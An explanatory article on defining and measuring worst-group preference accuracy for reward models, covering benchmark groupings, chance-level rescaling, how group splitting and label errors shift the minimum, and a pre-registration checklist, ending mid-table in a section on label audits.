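# Measuring worst-group preference accuracy reliably for reward models

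## What worst-group preference accuracy is

Worst-group preference accuracy measures how well a reward model performs on the kind of comparison it handles worst. A reward model is a program, usually a modified language model, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which should be higher for responses that people prefer or that are correct. Its accuracy is ordinarily measured as how often it gives the better of two responses the higher number. To find worst-group accuracy, evaluators calculate this separately for several groups of comparisons, for instance by topic, language or whether the better response is the longer one, and take the lowest result.

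Worst-group accuracy uses the minimum across groups because a model can have a high average accuracy over all comparisons and still fail on a whole class of them. The minimum is much harder to estimate than the average, and this causes most of the difficulties in using it.

### Reward models and preference pairs

Developers use reward models mainly for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of making a language model more helpful and safer. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes RLHF in two steps. Developers first train a reward model on a dataset of human preferences. They then use a reinforcement learning algorithm to adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores from the reward model. The reward model scores responses in place of people, who could not rate every response that a training run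 produces. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several finished responses and to filter training data. The reward model's errors affect the results in each of these uses. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers pushes the language model towards writing them.

The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt $x$ with two responses, one labelled as better ($y^+$) and one as worse ($y^-$). Much of the literature calls them "chosen" and "rejected". The label may come from a human rater, from an automatic check such as a test of computer code, or from another language model. Training usually follows the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, in which the probability that a person prefers $y^+$ depends only on the difference between the two scores $r$:

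$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^-) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model until this probability is high for the responses that the raters chose. A score of 3.1 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt, such as 2.4.

Preference accuracy uses only the sign of that difference, not its size. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the RewardBench test suite, counts a pair as a win if the reward model scores the better response higher, and reports the percentage of wins. A model that scores at random wins half the time. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of accuracy the primary metric for reward models, but objects that it treats all wrong rankings as equally harmful when some do no damage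 to training and a few help.

### The definitions in symbols

A group is a subset of the test pairs that a stated rule picks out. Suppose there are $K$ groups and group $g$ contains $n_g$ pairs. Write $c_i = 1$ if the reward model scores the better response in pair $i$ higher, and $c_i = 0$ if it does not. The measured accuracy of the group is then

$$\hat{A}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} c_i$$

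This number describes the particular pairs that someone happened to collect. The true group accuracy $A_g$, without the hat, is the accuracy the model would have on unlimited pairs drawn like those in the group:

$$A_g = P\big(r(x,y^+) > r(x,y^-)\big) \quad \text{for a random pair from group } g$$

Average accuracy is a weighted mean of the group accuracies, $\sum_g w_g A_g$, with weights that add up to one. If the weights follow group size, the result is the share of all pairs that the model ranks correctly. If every group gets the weight $1/K$, a group of 30 pairs counts as much as a group of 3,000. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) weights groups by their size in the training data, while RewardBench 2 takes an unweighted mean over its six domains. The two averages can differ widely, so "average accuracy" is ambiguous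 unless the weights are given.

The minimum comes in two versions as well:

$$A_{\text{worst}} = \min_g A_g \qquad\qquad \hat{A}_{\min} = \min_g \hat{A}_g$$

Worst-group accuracy, $A_{\text{worst}}$, is a fixed property of a reward model and a list of groups. The observed worst-group score, $\hat{A}_{\min}$, is calculated from a test set and would differ on fresh pairs. The group with the lowest measured accuracy may not be the one with the lowest true accuracy, and $\hat{A}_{\min}$ tends to fall below $A_{\text{worst}}$.

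Published definitions often describe only the observed worst-group accuracy but give it the name of the true one. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of shortcuts that machine learning models pick up from their data, defines worst-group accuracy as the minimum over groups of test samples. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) uses the lowest accuracy on any group within a dataset. Either formula is fine as long as its output is not read as $A_{\text{worst}}$. Razin and colleagues are more careful about ordinary accuracy. They define it as an expectation over a distribution of response pairs and treat benchmark scores as estimates of it. They note that the estimate may mislead if the benchmark's prompts and responses differ from those the reward model is given during training. The words "drawn like those in the group" require the two to match,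 and a larger sample of the same kind of pair does not make them match.

The measure comes from work on classifiers. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained image and text models on data with known shortcuts, such as photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. The bird classifier's test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group. For a classifier of hair colour in celebrity photographs, the accuracies were 94.8% and 41.1%. Sagawa and colleagues fixed the groups in advance, based on the known shortcuts, and distinguished the true worst-group error from its estimate on finite data.

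In their set-up, worst-group accuracy is also a lower bound on accuracy for any mix of the listed groups. If a future stream of pairs contains the same groups in new proportions $q_g$, accuracy on that stream is $\sum_g q_g A_g$. This is never lower than the smallest $A_g$, and equals it when the stream consists only of the worst group. The bound may fail if the stream includes an unlisted group or if the pairs within a group change.

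### Two models with the same average

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 preference pairs, the better response is the longer one in 850 pairs and the shorter one in the other 150. For now, we treat all percentages as true accuracies.

| | Better response longer (850) | Better response shorter (150) | Average by size | Average, equal weights | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 40% | 86.75% | 67.5% | 40% |
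| Model B | 88% | 80% | 86.8% | 84% | 80% |
| "Longer is better" | 100% | 0% | 85% | 50% | 0% |

Models A and B have about the same average accuracy, but model A does worse than chance when the better response is the shorter one. Reaching a similar average here doesn't require judging content, since a rule that always picks the longer response (last row) comes within two points of both models.

The tie in average accuracy depends on the mix of pairs. If the shorter response is better in a share $s$ of the pairs, model A averages $95 - 55s$ percent and model B $88 - 8s$, so they tie when $s$ is about 14.9%. Real datasets lie on both sides of that point. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the better response is longer in 87% of training pairs where a larger Gemma model wrote the better responses and a smaller one the worse, and in 55% of pairs in a preference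 dataset for the OLMo 2 models. If the better response is shorter in all the remaining pairs, model A would lead by 87.8% to 87.0% on the Gemma mix and trail by 70.4% to 84.4% on the OLMo mix. Worst-group accuracy would be the same on both mixes, at 40% for model A and 80% for model B.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) report a real case of the same pattern in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. They split a test set of about 5,000 pairs by whether the better response was the longer one, as it was in 58% of pairs. An ordinary reward model built on the language model Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.72% on those pairs and 56.88% on pairs where the worse response was longer. After a correction for length, it scored 73.60% and 65.70%. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 70.14% to 69.75%, while accuracy on the lower-scoring group rose by almost nine points. On a second base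 model, Gemma2-9B, accuracy on the lower-scoring group rose from 47.63% to 66.38%, and overall accuracy rose by about a point.

Their table can be checked by averaging the two group scores with weights of 58% and 42%, which should reproduce the overall accuracy. The weighted average is roughly half a point too high for every model they tested. Pairs of equal length, which belong to neither group, would explain the difference.

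The shorter-is-better group is the weak one for some reward models but not for others. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics questions with answers that varied in wordiness. An older model rewarded wordy answers, while some state-of-the-art models had overcorrected and penalised them.

### Who reports it, and for what

Much of the reporting on worst-group accuracy comes from researchers who claim to have removed a bias, usually toward length but also toward flattery. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the start of some training responses. They then tested on ordinary pairs and on flattering pairs, in which the worse response contained the phrase. When the phrase appeared mostly in better responses in a heavily altered training set,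 an ordinary reward model scored 86.4% on ordinary pairs and 79.7% on flattering ones, while their corrected model scored 87.2% and 86.2%. When the phrase appeared mostly in worse responses instead, the ordinary model did worse on ordinary pairs, scoring 82.3% on them and 90.7% on flattering ones.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) reports a "worst-case accuracy", which is the lowest accuracy across eight test sets that differ in how often a phrase of agreement accompanies the better response. Under flattery, it is 0.63 for the paper's method and 0.47 for an ordinary reward model. This measure differs from worst-group accuracy because each test set mixes groups, so the true accuracy on the worst set can be higher than worst-group accuracy but never lower.

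Fairness researchers use groups of people. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) score each pair by whether the reward model matched the human choice, and ask that performance be similar across demographic groups. Their criterion is the largest gap between any two groups, which can rank models differently from worst-group accuracy. A model with 60% accuracy in every group has no gap, but its worst-group accuracy is lower than model B's. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) breaks down one reward model's accuracy on a social bias test by the group each question concerns, and finds rates as far apart as 33% and 62.5%. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) finds significant group differences in average reward, rather than accuracy, in every reward model it examines. Other researchers group the raters. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee,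 Bullo and Gündüz (2025) argue that a single reward model trained on everyone's choices ends up favouring the dominant groups of annotators.

People choosing a reward model can find its worst-group accuracy in benchmark tables, as its lowest domain score. In RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), most domains have four responses per prompt, so chance accuracy in those domains is 25%. Gemini 2.5 Flash averages 77.7% and QRM-Gemma-2-27B averages 76.7%, but they score only 57.5% and 37.2% on following precise instructions, the lowest domain for both. These lower scores matter far more than the averages to someone who needs a language model to obey formatting rules. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) found signs that low category scores predict the quality of the trained language model better than averages do.

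### How the number misleads

The lowest-scoring group is often small. One subset of RewardBench has 28 pairs, so a single pair moves its score by 3.6 points. Evaluators usually pick the worst group after seeing the scores, and a group can come last by chance as well as through a real weakness. The minimum also depends on how the designer chooses the groups. Adding a group or splitting one in two can lower the true minimum but never raise it, so a longer list tends to produce a lower figure for the same reward model. Improving the worst group may also make the reward model worse in ways that the minimum does not show. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites two corrections for length that lowered overall preference accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer response.

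## Defining the groups before looking at the scores

The worst group on a benchmark can only be one that its designers included. They choose the kinds of prompt, how subtle to make the wrong responses and what counts as a success, and these choices often settle which group will be worst before anyone tests a model. The 20 best open models that Lambert and colleagues list on RewardBench all score lower on the Chat Hard section than on Chat, Safety or Reasoning. The designers had filled Chat Hard with trick questions and with pairs meant to fool automatic judges. The 21 top models that Malik and colleagues list on RewardBench 2 all score lowest in the same domain, precise instruction following.

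When the same group comes last for every model, the worst-group score is just that group's score, and reporting it under the group's name is clearer. The minimums on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 then measure different skills, so a model's drop from one to the other is not evidence that it got worse at anything. The pattern has exceptions. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Rubric-RM-8B, a model trained to grade responses against written criteria, on part of RewardBench 2. It scored 43.9% on precise instruction following but only 37.2% on safety.

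### What the benchmarks count as a group

RewardBench has 2,985 preference pairs in four main sections, which divide into 23 subsets. A fifth section, Prior Sets, holds older test sets and gets half the weight of the others in the final score.

| Section | Subsets and number of pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | AlpacaEval Easy 100, Length 95, Hard 95; MT Bench Easy 28, Medium 40 | 358 |
| Chat Hard | MT Bench Hard 37; LLMBar Natural 100, Neighbor 134, GPTInst 92, GPTOut 47, Manual 46 | 456 |
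| Safety | Refusals Dangerous 100, Refusals Offensive 100; XSTest Should Refuse 154, Should Respond 250; Do Not Answer 136 | 740 |
| Reasoning | PRM Math 447; code in C++, Go, JavaScript, Java, Python and Rust, 164 each | 1,431 |
| Prior Sets | Anthropic Helpful 6,192; Anthropic HHH 221; SHP 1,741; Summarize 9,000 | 17,154 |

A designer can set a group's difficulty by choosing how far apart the two responses are rated, as in the three MT Bench subsets. The better response had a rating of 10 and the worse one a rating of 1 in the easy subset, while the ratings were 7–8 against 5–6 in the hard one. The designers put the hard subset in Chat Hard and the other two in Chat, so the Chat score leaves out the closest of these comparisons.

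RewardBench 2 has 1,865 cases in six domains: factuality (475), precise instruction following (160), mathematics (183), safety (450), focus (495) and ties (102). The factuality count is slightly uncertain because the two components listed in the paper's appendix, 213 and 269, add up to 482. In the first five domains, the reward model succeeds on a case only if it scores the one correct response above all three wrong ones, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

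Questions in the Ties domain instead have several correct answers, as in "Name a color of the rainbow". Part of the domain's score is an accuracy, which requires every correct answer to score higher than every wrong one. The other part depends on whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

Malik and colleagues also describe decisions that made a domain easier or harder. Factual errors were harder for reward models to catch when another language model had made them naturally than when a prompt had requested them. Using only natural errors would have lowered factuality scores and left fewer cases, so they mixed the two kinds. For precise instruction following, they dropped the strictest word-level constraints, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, because meeting them tended to spoil the response.

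*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) classifies each of its cases in two ways. The first is by domain: chat (129 cases), safety (441), mathematics (529) and code (228). The safety cases are 157 harmless prompts that should be answered and 284 harmful ones that should be refused. The paper's text gives 183 chat cases, but the 129 in its table is probably right. It fits the total of 1,327 cases reported in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), and Yue and colleagues also counted 129.

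The second kind of group is based on style. Each case has three versions of the right response and three of the wrong one: concise, long in plain text, and long with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing each right version with each wrong one gives nine comparisons per case. In three "normal" comparisons, both responses have the same style. In three "easy" ones, the right response has the more elaborate style, and in three "hard" ones, the wrong response does.

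*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) creates its groups by altering the text of RewardBench pairs in ways that should not change which response is better. Its 28 alterations apply to different pairs. The group sizes below come from the RewardBench table and are upper limits, because Wu and colleagues leave out pairs that an alteration fails to change.

| Alterations | Apply to | Pairs, at most |
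|---|---|---|
| 5, such as adding quotation marks | all pairs | 2,985 |
| 4, such as spaces around punctuation | all except code | 2,001 |
| 10, such as paraphrases and typing errors | all except code and mathematics | 1,554 |
| 4, such as misleading code comments | Python code | 164 |
| 1, swapping the format of the final answers | mathematics | 447 |
| 4 "jailbreak" prompts, which urge a model to ignore its safety rules | safety pairs where refusing is better | 490 |

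The first of the two parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the benchmark of Frick and colleagues, has 16,038 pairs on which users of the website Chatbot Arena voted. It includes 4,583 instruction-following prompts, 5,195 hard prompts and 2,564 mathematics prompts, and a prompt can be in more than one category. These counts add up to 12,342, so at least 3,696 pairs are in none of the three. The pairs also divide by language: English (8,842), Chinese (1,823), Russian (1,779), German (568), Korean (338), Japanese (321), and more than a hundred others that share the remaining 2,367, an average of about 20 each. Accuracy leaves out pairs that the voter called a tie, so a group can have fewer scored pairs than these counts.

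The second part of PPE has 2,555 prompts from five existing tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Each prompt has 32 responses that a program has marked right or wrong. To measure pairwise accuracy, Frick and colleagues drew five pairs per prompt, each with one right and one wrong response. With few exceptions, they discarded prompts where the language model got fewer than 10% or more than 90% of its responses right. The scores therefore describe prompts of middling difficulty for the models that wrote the responses.

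### Splitting and merging groups

Suppose group $g$ consists of two parts, $a$ and $b$, which make up shares $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ of its pairs. The group's accuracy is the weighted mean of the accuracies of its parts:

$$A_g = \lambda A_a + (1-\lambda) A_b \;\ge\; \min(A_a, A_b)$$

A weighted mean is never smaller than the smallest value in it, so replacing $g$ with its two parts either lowers the minimum over the list or leaves it unchanged. The same holds for any number of parts, since we can split repeatedly.

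Splitting a group cannot raise worst-group accuracy, but it can lower it. For example, a group of 300 pairs with 74% accuracy may consist of 150 pairs at 82% and 150 at 66%. If the next-lowest group is at 78%, splitting lowers worst-group accuracy from 74% to 66%. If another group is already at 60%, the minimum stays at 60%. The reward model is the same in both cases. The same rule holds for measured accuracies, where chance differences between small parts push the minimum down further.

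If we keep splitting groups until each contains a single pair, each group's accuracy is either 0 or 100%, and the worst-group accuracy is 0 for any model that makes even one mistake.

Merging groups hides failures by the same arithmetic. If a group's accuracy is $A_g$, the model could get every pair in some part of the group wrong, as long as that part makes up no more than $1-A_g$ of the group. In RewardBench, a model that got all 28 MT Bench Easy pairs wrong and the other 330 Chat pairs right would score 92.2% on Chat. Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO has that Chat score in Lambert and colleagues' table. Its mistakes are very unlikely to be those 28 pairs, but we can't rule that out from the section score alone.

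Merging groups is especially misleading when they require opposite behaviour. A rule that always prefers a refusal would get all 284 harmful prompts in RM-Bench right and all 157 harmless ones wrong. Its pooled safety accuracy would be 64.4%, which looks like mediocre judgement on both kinds of prompt.

Crossing two groupings also splits groups, as RM-Bench shows. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B ranks first in Liu and colleagues' table, with an average of 70.1%. On the same test cases, its lowest group score is 54.5% (on code) if the groups are the four domains, and 46.6% (on hard comparisons) if they are the three style levels. If the groups are combinations of domain and style, the lowest is at most 28.4%, its score on hard mathematics comparisons.

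The choice of grouping can also reverse a comparison between models:

| | Average | Lowest domain | Lowest style level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7b | 65.9% | 56.9% (code) | 40.2% (hard) |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 64.8% | 49.6% (code) | 57.5% (easy) |

Eurus leads SOLAR in worst-group accuracy by about seven points when the groups are domains, but trails it by about 17 when they are style levels. SOLAR scores lowest on the style level labelled "easy" because it is more accurate when the correct response is the plainer one. The labels reflect which levels the designers expected to be difficult, and a particular model may score lowest on a different one.

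### Coarse or fine groups

The main argument for fine groups is that the mix of prompts within a group may change too, and worst-group accuracy is then no longer a lower bound. In the example with 300 pairs, someone whose prompts all resemble the second half will see 66% accuracy, although the lower bound from the unsplit list was 74%. A finer list protects against more of these shifts. It also makes the result easier to act on, since "fails on harmless prompts that sound dangerous" is specific enough to suggest a remedy, unlike "weak on safety".

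Coarse groups give less noisy scores because they contain more pairs. If evaluators divided PPE into a separate group for every language, most groups would have about 20 pairs, and one pair would move a group's score by five points. The lowest of a hundred such scores would be weak evidence about how well a reward model handles that language. Coarse groups are also easier to compare across studies, because two research teams are more likely to agree on what counts as code than on what counts as a subtly misleading question. Finally, a fine group may be so rare in use that a model's failures on it hardly matter.

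Scores alone can't settle how finely to divide the groups, since splitting can always lower the minimum and merging can always raise it. A reasonable rule is to split a group when there is a reason, known in advance, to expect accuracy to differ between its parts, and when that difference would change someone's decision. The two halves of a safety domain meet both conditions. The six programming languages in RewardBench probably don't for someone choosing a general chat model, but they do for someone who works only in Rust. An evaluator can also report accuracy on fine groups while taking the minimum over coarser ones, as long as they state which groups the minimum comes from.

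### Different chance levels and scoring rules

Taking the minimum score over groups can be misleading when the groups have different numbers of responses per prompt, because random scoring then gets a different accuracy in each group. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scores 42.5% on precise instruction following in RewardBench 2, where random scoring gets 25%, and 54.5% on code in RM-Bench, where random scoring gets 50%. The minimum is the instruction-following score, even though the model is 17.5 points above chance there and only 4.5 points above chance on code.

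A common remedy is to rescale each accuracy $A$ by its chance level $c$:

$$S = \frac{A - c}{1 - c}$$

The result is 0 at chance, 1 for a perfect score and negative below chance. For the Skywork model, it is 0.23 on instruction following and 0.09 on code, so the order of the two groups reverses.

The same problem affects averages. Wang and colleagues compare reward models by their mean score on six benchmarks. One of these, RewardBench 2, uses four responses per case, and the others use pairs. The model internlm2-7b-reward scores 53.4% on RewardBench 2, its lowest score of the six. After rescaling with chance levels of 25% for RewardBench 2 and 50% for the others, that score becomes its highest, at 0.38, and the others range from 0.19 to 0.34. The 0.38 is approximate because the RewardBench 2 score includes Ties.

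The rescaled score corrects for guessing but not for difficulty, so 0.2 on hard mathematics is not equivalent to 0.2 on simple chat. A perfect score may also be unreachable. Lambert and colleagues note that disagreement between annotators limits accuracy on some older preference sets to 60–70%, or a rescaled score of 0.2 to 0.4. Dividing by $1-c$ also magnifies sampling error, by a factor of two for pairs and 1.33 for four responses.

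Random scoring may also be the wrong baseline. On the coding pairs in PPE, Frick and colleagues report 31% accuracy for NaiveVerbosityModel, evidently a rule that favours longer responses. Ignoring ties in length, the opposite rule would get about 69%, or a rescaled score of 0.38, without understanding code. Only one of the 15 other models in their table does better. Evaluators should therefore report the scores of simple rules such as "longer is better" and "shorter is better" alongside the chance level.

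The better solution, where the individual scores are available, is to apply one scoring rule to all the data. An evaluator can turn each four-response case into three pairs, each consisting of the correct response and one of the wrong ones, and compute ordinary preference accuracy. A formula can't do this from the published percentage. A case that the model wins contributes three correct pairs, while a case that it loses may contribute none, one or two. If best-of-four accuracy is $B$, pairwise accuracy $P$ can therefore lie anywhere in the range

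$$B \;\le\; P \;\le\; B + \tfrac{2}{3}(1-B)$$

For the Skywork model's 42.5%, the range is 42.5% to 80.8%. Rescoring is also impossible for language models that judge by naming the best of four responses, since they don't score the other three.

The Ties domain does not fit into a shared minimum, even after rescaling, and is best reported separately. Its chance level changes from question to question. If a question has $k$ correct answers and $m$ wrong ones, random scoring ranks every correct answer above every wrong one with probability $1/\binom{k+m}{k}$, which is 1 in 6 for two correct and two wrong answers and 1 in 120 for seven correct and three wrong. In addition, the part of the score that concerns gaps is not an accuracy.

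### Three things called "worst case"

Papers on reward models use "worst case" for at least three different minimums. The first, defined earlier, is the lowest accuracy over named groups of pairs.

The second is the lowest accuracy over alterations of the input. Here the pairs stay the same and their wording changes. It comes in two versions. Let $c_i^t$ be 1 if the model ranks pair $i$ correctly after alteration $t$, and 0 if it does not. For $n$ pairs,

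$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_t c_i^t \;\le\; \min_t \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i^t$$

The right-hand side is the accuracy under the single most damaging alteration. The left-hand side is stricter because it counts a pair as correct only if the model ranks it correctly under every alteration. If two alterations each cause errors on 20% of the pairs, but on different pairs, the right-hand side is 80% and the left-hand side is 60%. The left-hand side suits a setting where an opponent can choose the wording for each prompt.

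Wu and colleagues mainly report average drops in accuracy, but the looser version can be computed from their full results. The lowest accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 over all 28 alterations is 15%, on Python code where the wrong program is added after the right one and the right program after the wrong one, with the added code having no effect in either case. Over the ten alterations that imitate everyday noise, such as paraphrases and typing errors, its lowest accuracy is 59%. Another model, Self-taught-evaluator-llama3.1-70B, falls to 8% under one of the jailbreak prompts, while the Skywork model stays at 90% under the same prompt.

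Adding alterations can lower this minimum but never raise it, just as with adding groups. The 15% and 59% also come from different pairs, at most 164 in one case and 1,554 in the other. The minimum therefore depends on both the effect of the alteration and the difficulty of the pairs, so a fair comparison needs the unaltered accuracy on the same pairs, which is 93% for Python. The minimum is also valid only if the better response is still better after the change. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their paraphrases and similar alterations do not guarantee this.

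The third minimum is over test sets in which a misleading feature accompanies the better response to different degrees. The "worst-case accuracy" of Ng and colleagues, with its eight test sets, is of this kind. Suppose that a phrase of agreement appears in exactly one response of each pair, and in the better one in a share $\rho$ of the pairs. If accuracy is $A_1$ when the phrase is in the better response and $A_0$ when it is in the worse one, then accuracy on the whole test set is

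$$A(\rho) = \rho A_1 + (1-\rho)A_0$$

This is a straight line in $\rho$, so its lowest point is at one end of the tested range, and a narrower range makes the same model look more robust. With $A_1 = 90\%$ and $A_0 = 50\%$, a range of $\rho$ from 0.1 to 0.9 gives a worst case of 54%. Only a range that starts at 0 gives the worst-group accuracy of 50%.

A reader can also use the line to recover the group accuracies from published results. If accuracy is 82% at $\rho = 0.8$ and 58% at $\rho = 0.2$, the slope is 40 points, so $A_1$ is 90% and $A_0$ is 50%. This assumes that the test sets differ only in their mix of groups.

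### What to write down beforehand

Evaluators should fix the following choices before they run any reward model on the test pairs. Readers checking a published number can use the same list to see which choices were left open.

- **The rule for each group.** A rule should let another person sort the same pairs into the same groups from the prompts, responses and labels, without seeing any reward model's scores. "Longer" needs a unit, such as characters or tokens, and a place for pairs of equal length. If a classifier assigns the topics, the rule should name the classifier and its version. Groups discovered from the scores need fresh pairs for their evaluation.
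- **The scoring rule and chance level.** All groups in one minimum should share both, or the report should explain how it rescaled them and give the raw accuracies too.
- **The minimum size, and what happens to groups below it.** Size should mean the number of separate prompts, because pairs from one prompt tend to succeed or fail together. RM-Bench has 1,587 hard mathematics comparisons but only 529 mathematics cases. Evaluators can merge small groups into an "other" group, which may hide a failure, or report them outside the minimum. Setting aside data for tuning shrinks groups as well. Yue and colleagues used 100 cases from each domain of RewardBench 2 to develop their method, which left 60 for testing precise instruction following, the domain where most models do worst.
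- **Overlaps.** A pair that is both a mathematics prompt and a hard prompt can count in both groups, or the evaluator can make a separate group for each combination. Three overlapping categories produce up to eight combinations, including "none of these". Counting pairs twice does no harm to a minimum, but an average over overlapping groups gives some pairs extra weight.
- **Ties.** Human voters may call a pair a tie, and the evaluator must decide whether to drop it. A reward model may also give two responses the same score. RewardBench counts a win only if the better response scores strictly higher. When Malik and colleagues have language models rate responses from 1 to 10, they give half a point for a two-way tie at the top and a quarter for a four-way tie. A judge that rated everything 7 would score 0% under the first rule and 25% under the second.
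- **Which groups are excluded, and why.** Malik and colleagues left four categories out of their safety domain, including subjective matters and underspecified queries, because people disagree about the right behaviour. Frick and colleagues removed conversations that a moderation tool had flagged as potentially harmful, so the human-vote part of PPE can reveal little about safety failures. Yue and colleagues report RewardBench 2 without Ties, of which their 100 development cases would have left two. An exclusion can change the result considerably. On RewardBench, the lowest section score of tulu-2-dpo-70b is 60.5% without Prior Sets and 52.8% with it.

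## Checking how accurate the labels in each group are

A reward model may score 60% in a group because it often prefers the worse response, because many of the labels are wrong, or because people disagree about which response is better. Preference accuracy can't distinguish these causes, because it counts every mismatch with the label as the model's mistake. Benchmark designers use different labelling methods for different groups, so the group with the lowest accuracy may just have the least reliable labels.

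### How wrong labels change a score

Let $a$ be the model's accuracy against correct labels and $e$ the share of labels in the group that are wrong. The model matches a label when both are right or when both are wrong, since with only two responses a mistaken model and a mistaken label must pick the same one. If the label errors are unrelated to the model's errors, these two cases have probabilities $a(1-e)$ and $(1-a)e$. The measured accuracy is their sum:

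$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e)$$

A model with $a = 90\%$ scores 86% when 5% of the labels are wrong and 70% when 25% are wrong. Two groups with these error rates would be 16 points apart even though the model judges both equally well. Even a perfect model scores only $1-e$. Random errors move every score towards 50%, so they raise the score of a model that is worse than chance.

An evaluator who knows the label error rate $e$ can calculate the true accuracy $a$ from the measured accuracy $m$ using $a = (m-e)/(1-2e)$. When $e$ is 25%, this correction doubles any sampling error in $m$.

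Wrong labels distort a group's measured accuracy more when the label also decides which pairs belong to the group, as when a group contains the pairs whose better response is the shorter one. In a set of 1,000 pairs, the longer response might be truly better in 850 and the shorter one in 150. If annotators mislabel a random 10% of each kind, 85 pairs enter the shorter-is-better group by mistake and 15 leave it. That group now has 220 pairs, 39% of them mislabelled, while only 2% of the other group's 780 labels are wrong. A model with 90% accuracy on both kinds of pair would score 88% in the longer-is-better group and 59% in the shorter-is-better group.

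The formula assumes that every pair has a correct answer. It also assumes that labels are wrong equally often on pairs the model gets right and pairs it gets wrong. The second assumption is doubtful, since a pair that is hard for people may be hard for the model too. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that reward models' scores track human ratings much less closely on responses that annotators disagree about.

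Labels and models can also share a bias. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on preference data with randomly swapped labels. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with no swaps to 0.39 with half the labels swapped. Noisy training data may therefore leave a model with a bias toward longer responses, which the test labels may share. The formula no longer holds if the model's errors and the label errors are related in this way. If $a$ is 80% and $e$ is 20%, unrelated errors give a measured accuracy of 68%. Measured accuracy is 100% if the labels are wrong on exactly the pairs that the model gets wrong, and 60% if they are wrong only where the model is right.

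### Agreement between annotators

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites findings that, on preference data, Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers about 63% of the time and OpenAI's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

A model's highest possible score is above the agreement rate between two annotators, because errors by either annotator lower agreement. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) used the agreement rate itself as an approximate upper bound for a classifier. If each annotator errs independently at rate $e$, they agree with probability $1-2e(1-e)$, which is the formula above with $a = 1-e$. Agreement of 63% then implies that about 24% of one annotator's labels are wrong, so a perfect model would match about 76% of them. For agreement of 72.6%, the corresponding figures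 are about 16% and 84%.

The ceiling rises further when each label is a majority vote. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an AI judge rated 168 images. The judge agreed with the four-person majority more than any two of the people agreed with each other.

Accuracy ceilings also differ from group to group. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) measured how often individual listeners sided with the majority on pairs of speech clips with a clear majority. The rate was 88.7% on a test set with many audible flaws and 76.4% on clean commercial speech. A predictor that scored 75% on both would be close to the ceiling on the clean speech but well below it on the flawed clips.

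Crowd votes have a particularly low ceiling. The human-preference part of PPE has one vote per pair, from a total of 6,120 people. The best judge that Frick and colleagues tested, an ensemble of language models, matched 68.6% of the votes that were not ties. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), averaged judgements matched 69.6% of individual votes on a different sample from the same website. $e$ can't be calculated from either figure alone, because the judge's true accuracy is also unknown. For PPE, 31% of the votes would be wrong if the ensemble were always right, and 19% if it were right 80% of the time.

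The 68.6% figure is not a fixed limit either. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, report 77.3% on the same votes for a reward model with 8 billion parameters. That model warrants some caution, because Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that on other preference benchmarks its preferences matched labels that were probably wrong 78% of the time, against 38% for comparable models. This could mean that benchmark data leaked into its training. They did not test the model on PPE.

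A human vote may be right even when several AI judges all contradict it. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), three judges all contradicted the human vote on 15.8% of 2,351 comparisons, compared with the 3.5% expected if each judge had disagreed with the vote independently. Either the voter chose badly or the judges share a bias, and one vote isn't enough to tell which.

### Audits of benchmark labels

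Land and Bikel looked for mislabelled cases by comparing the answers of 114 models. Stronger models should match a correct label more often than weaker ones. The method flags a case when the opposite pattern fits better. After reading arguments for both sides, GPT-5.4 judged 81% of the flagged cases and 3% of the others to be mislabelled or a matter of taste.

| Benchmark | Share of cases flagged |
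|---|---|
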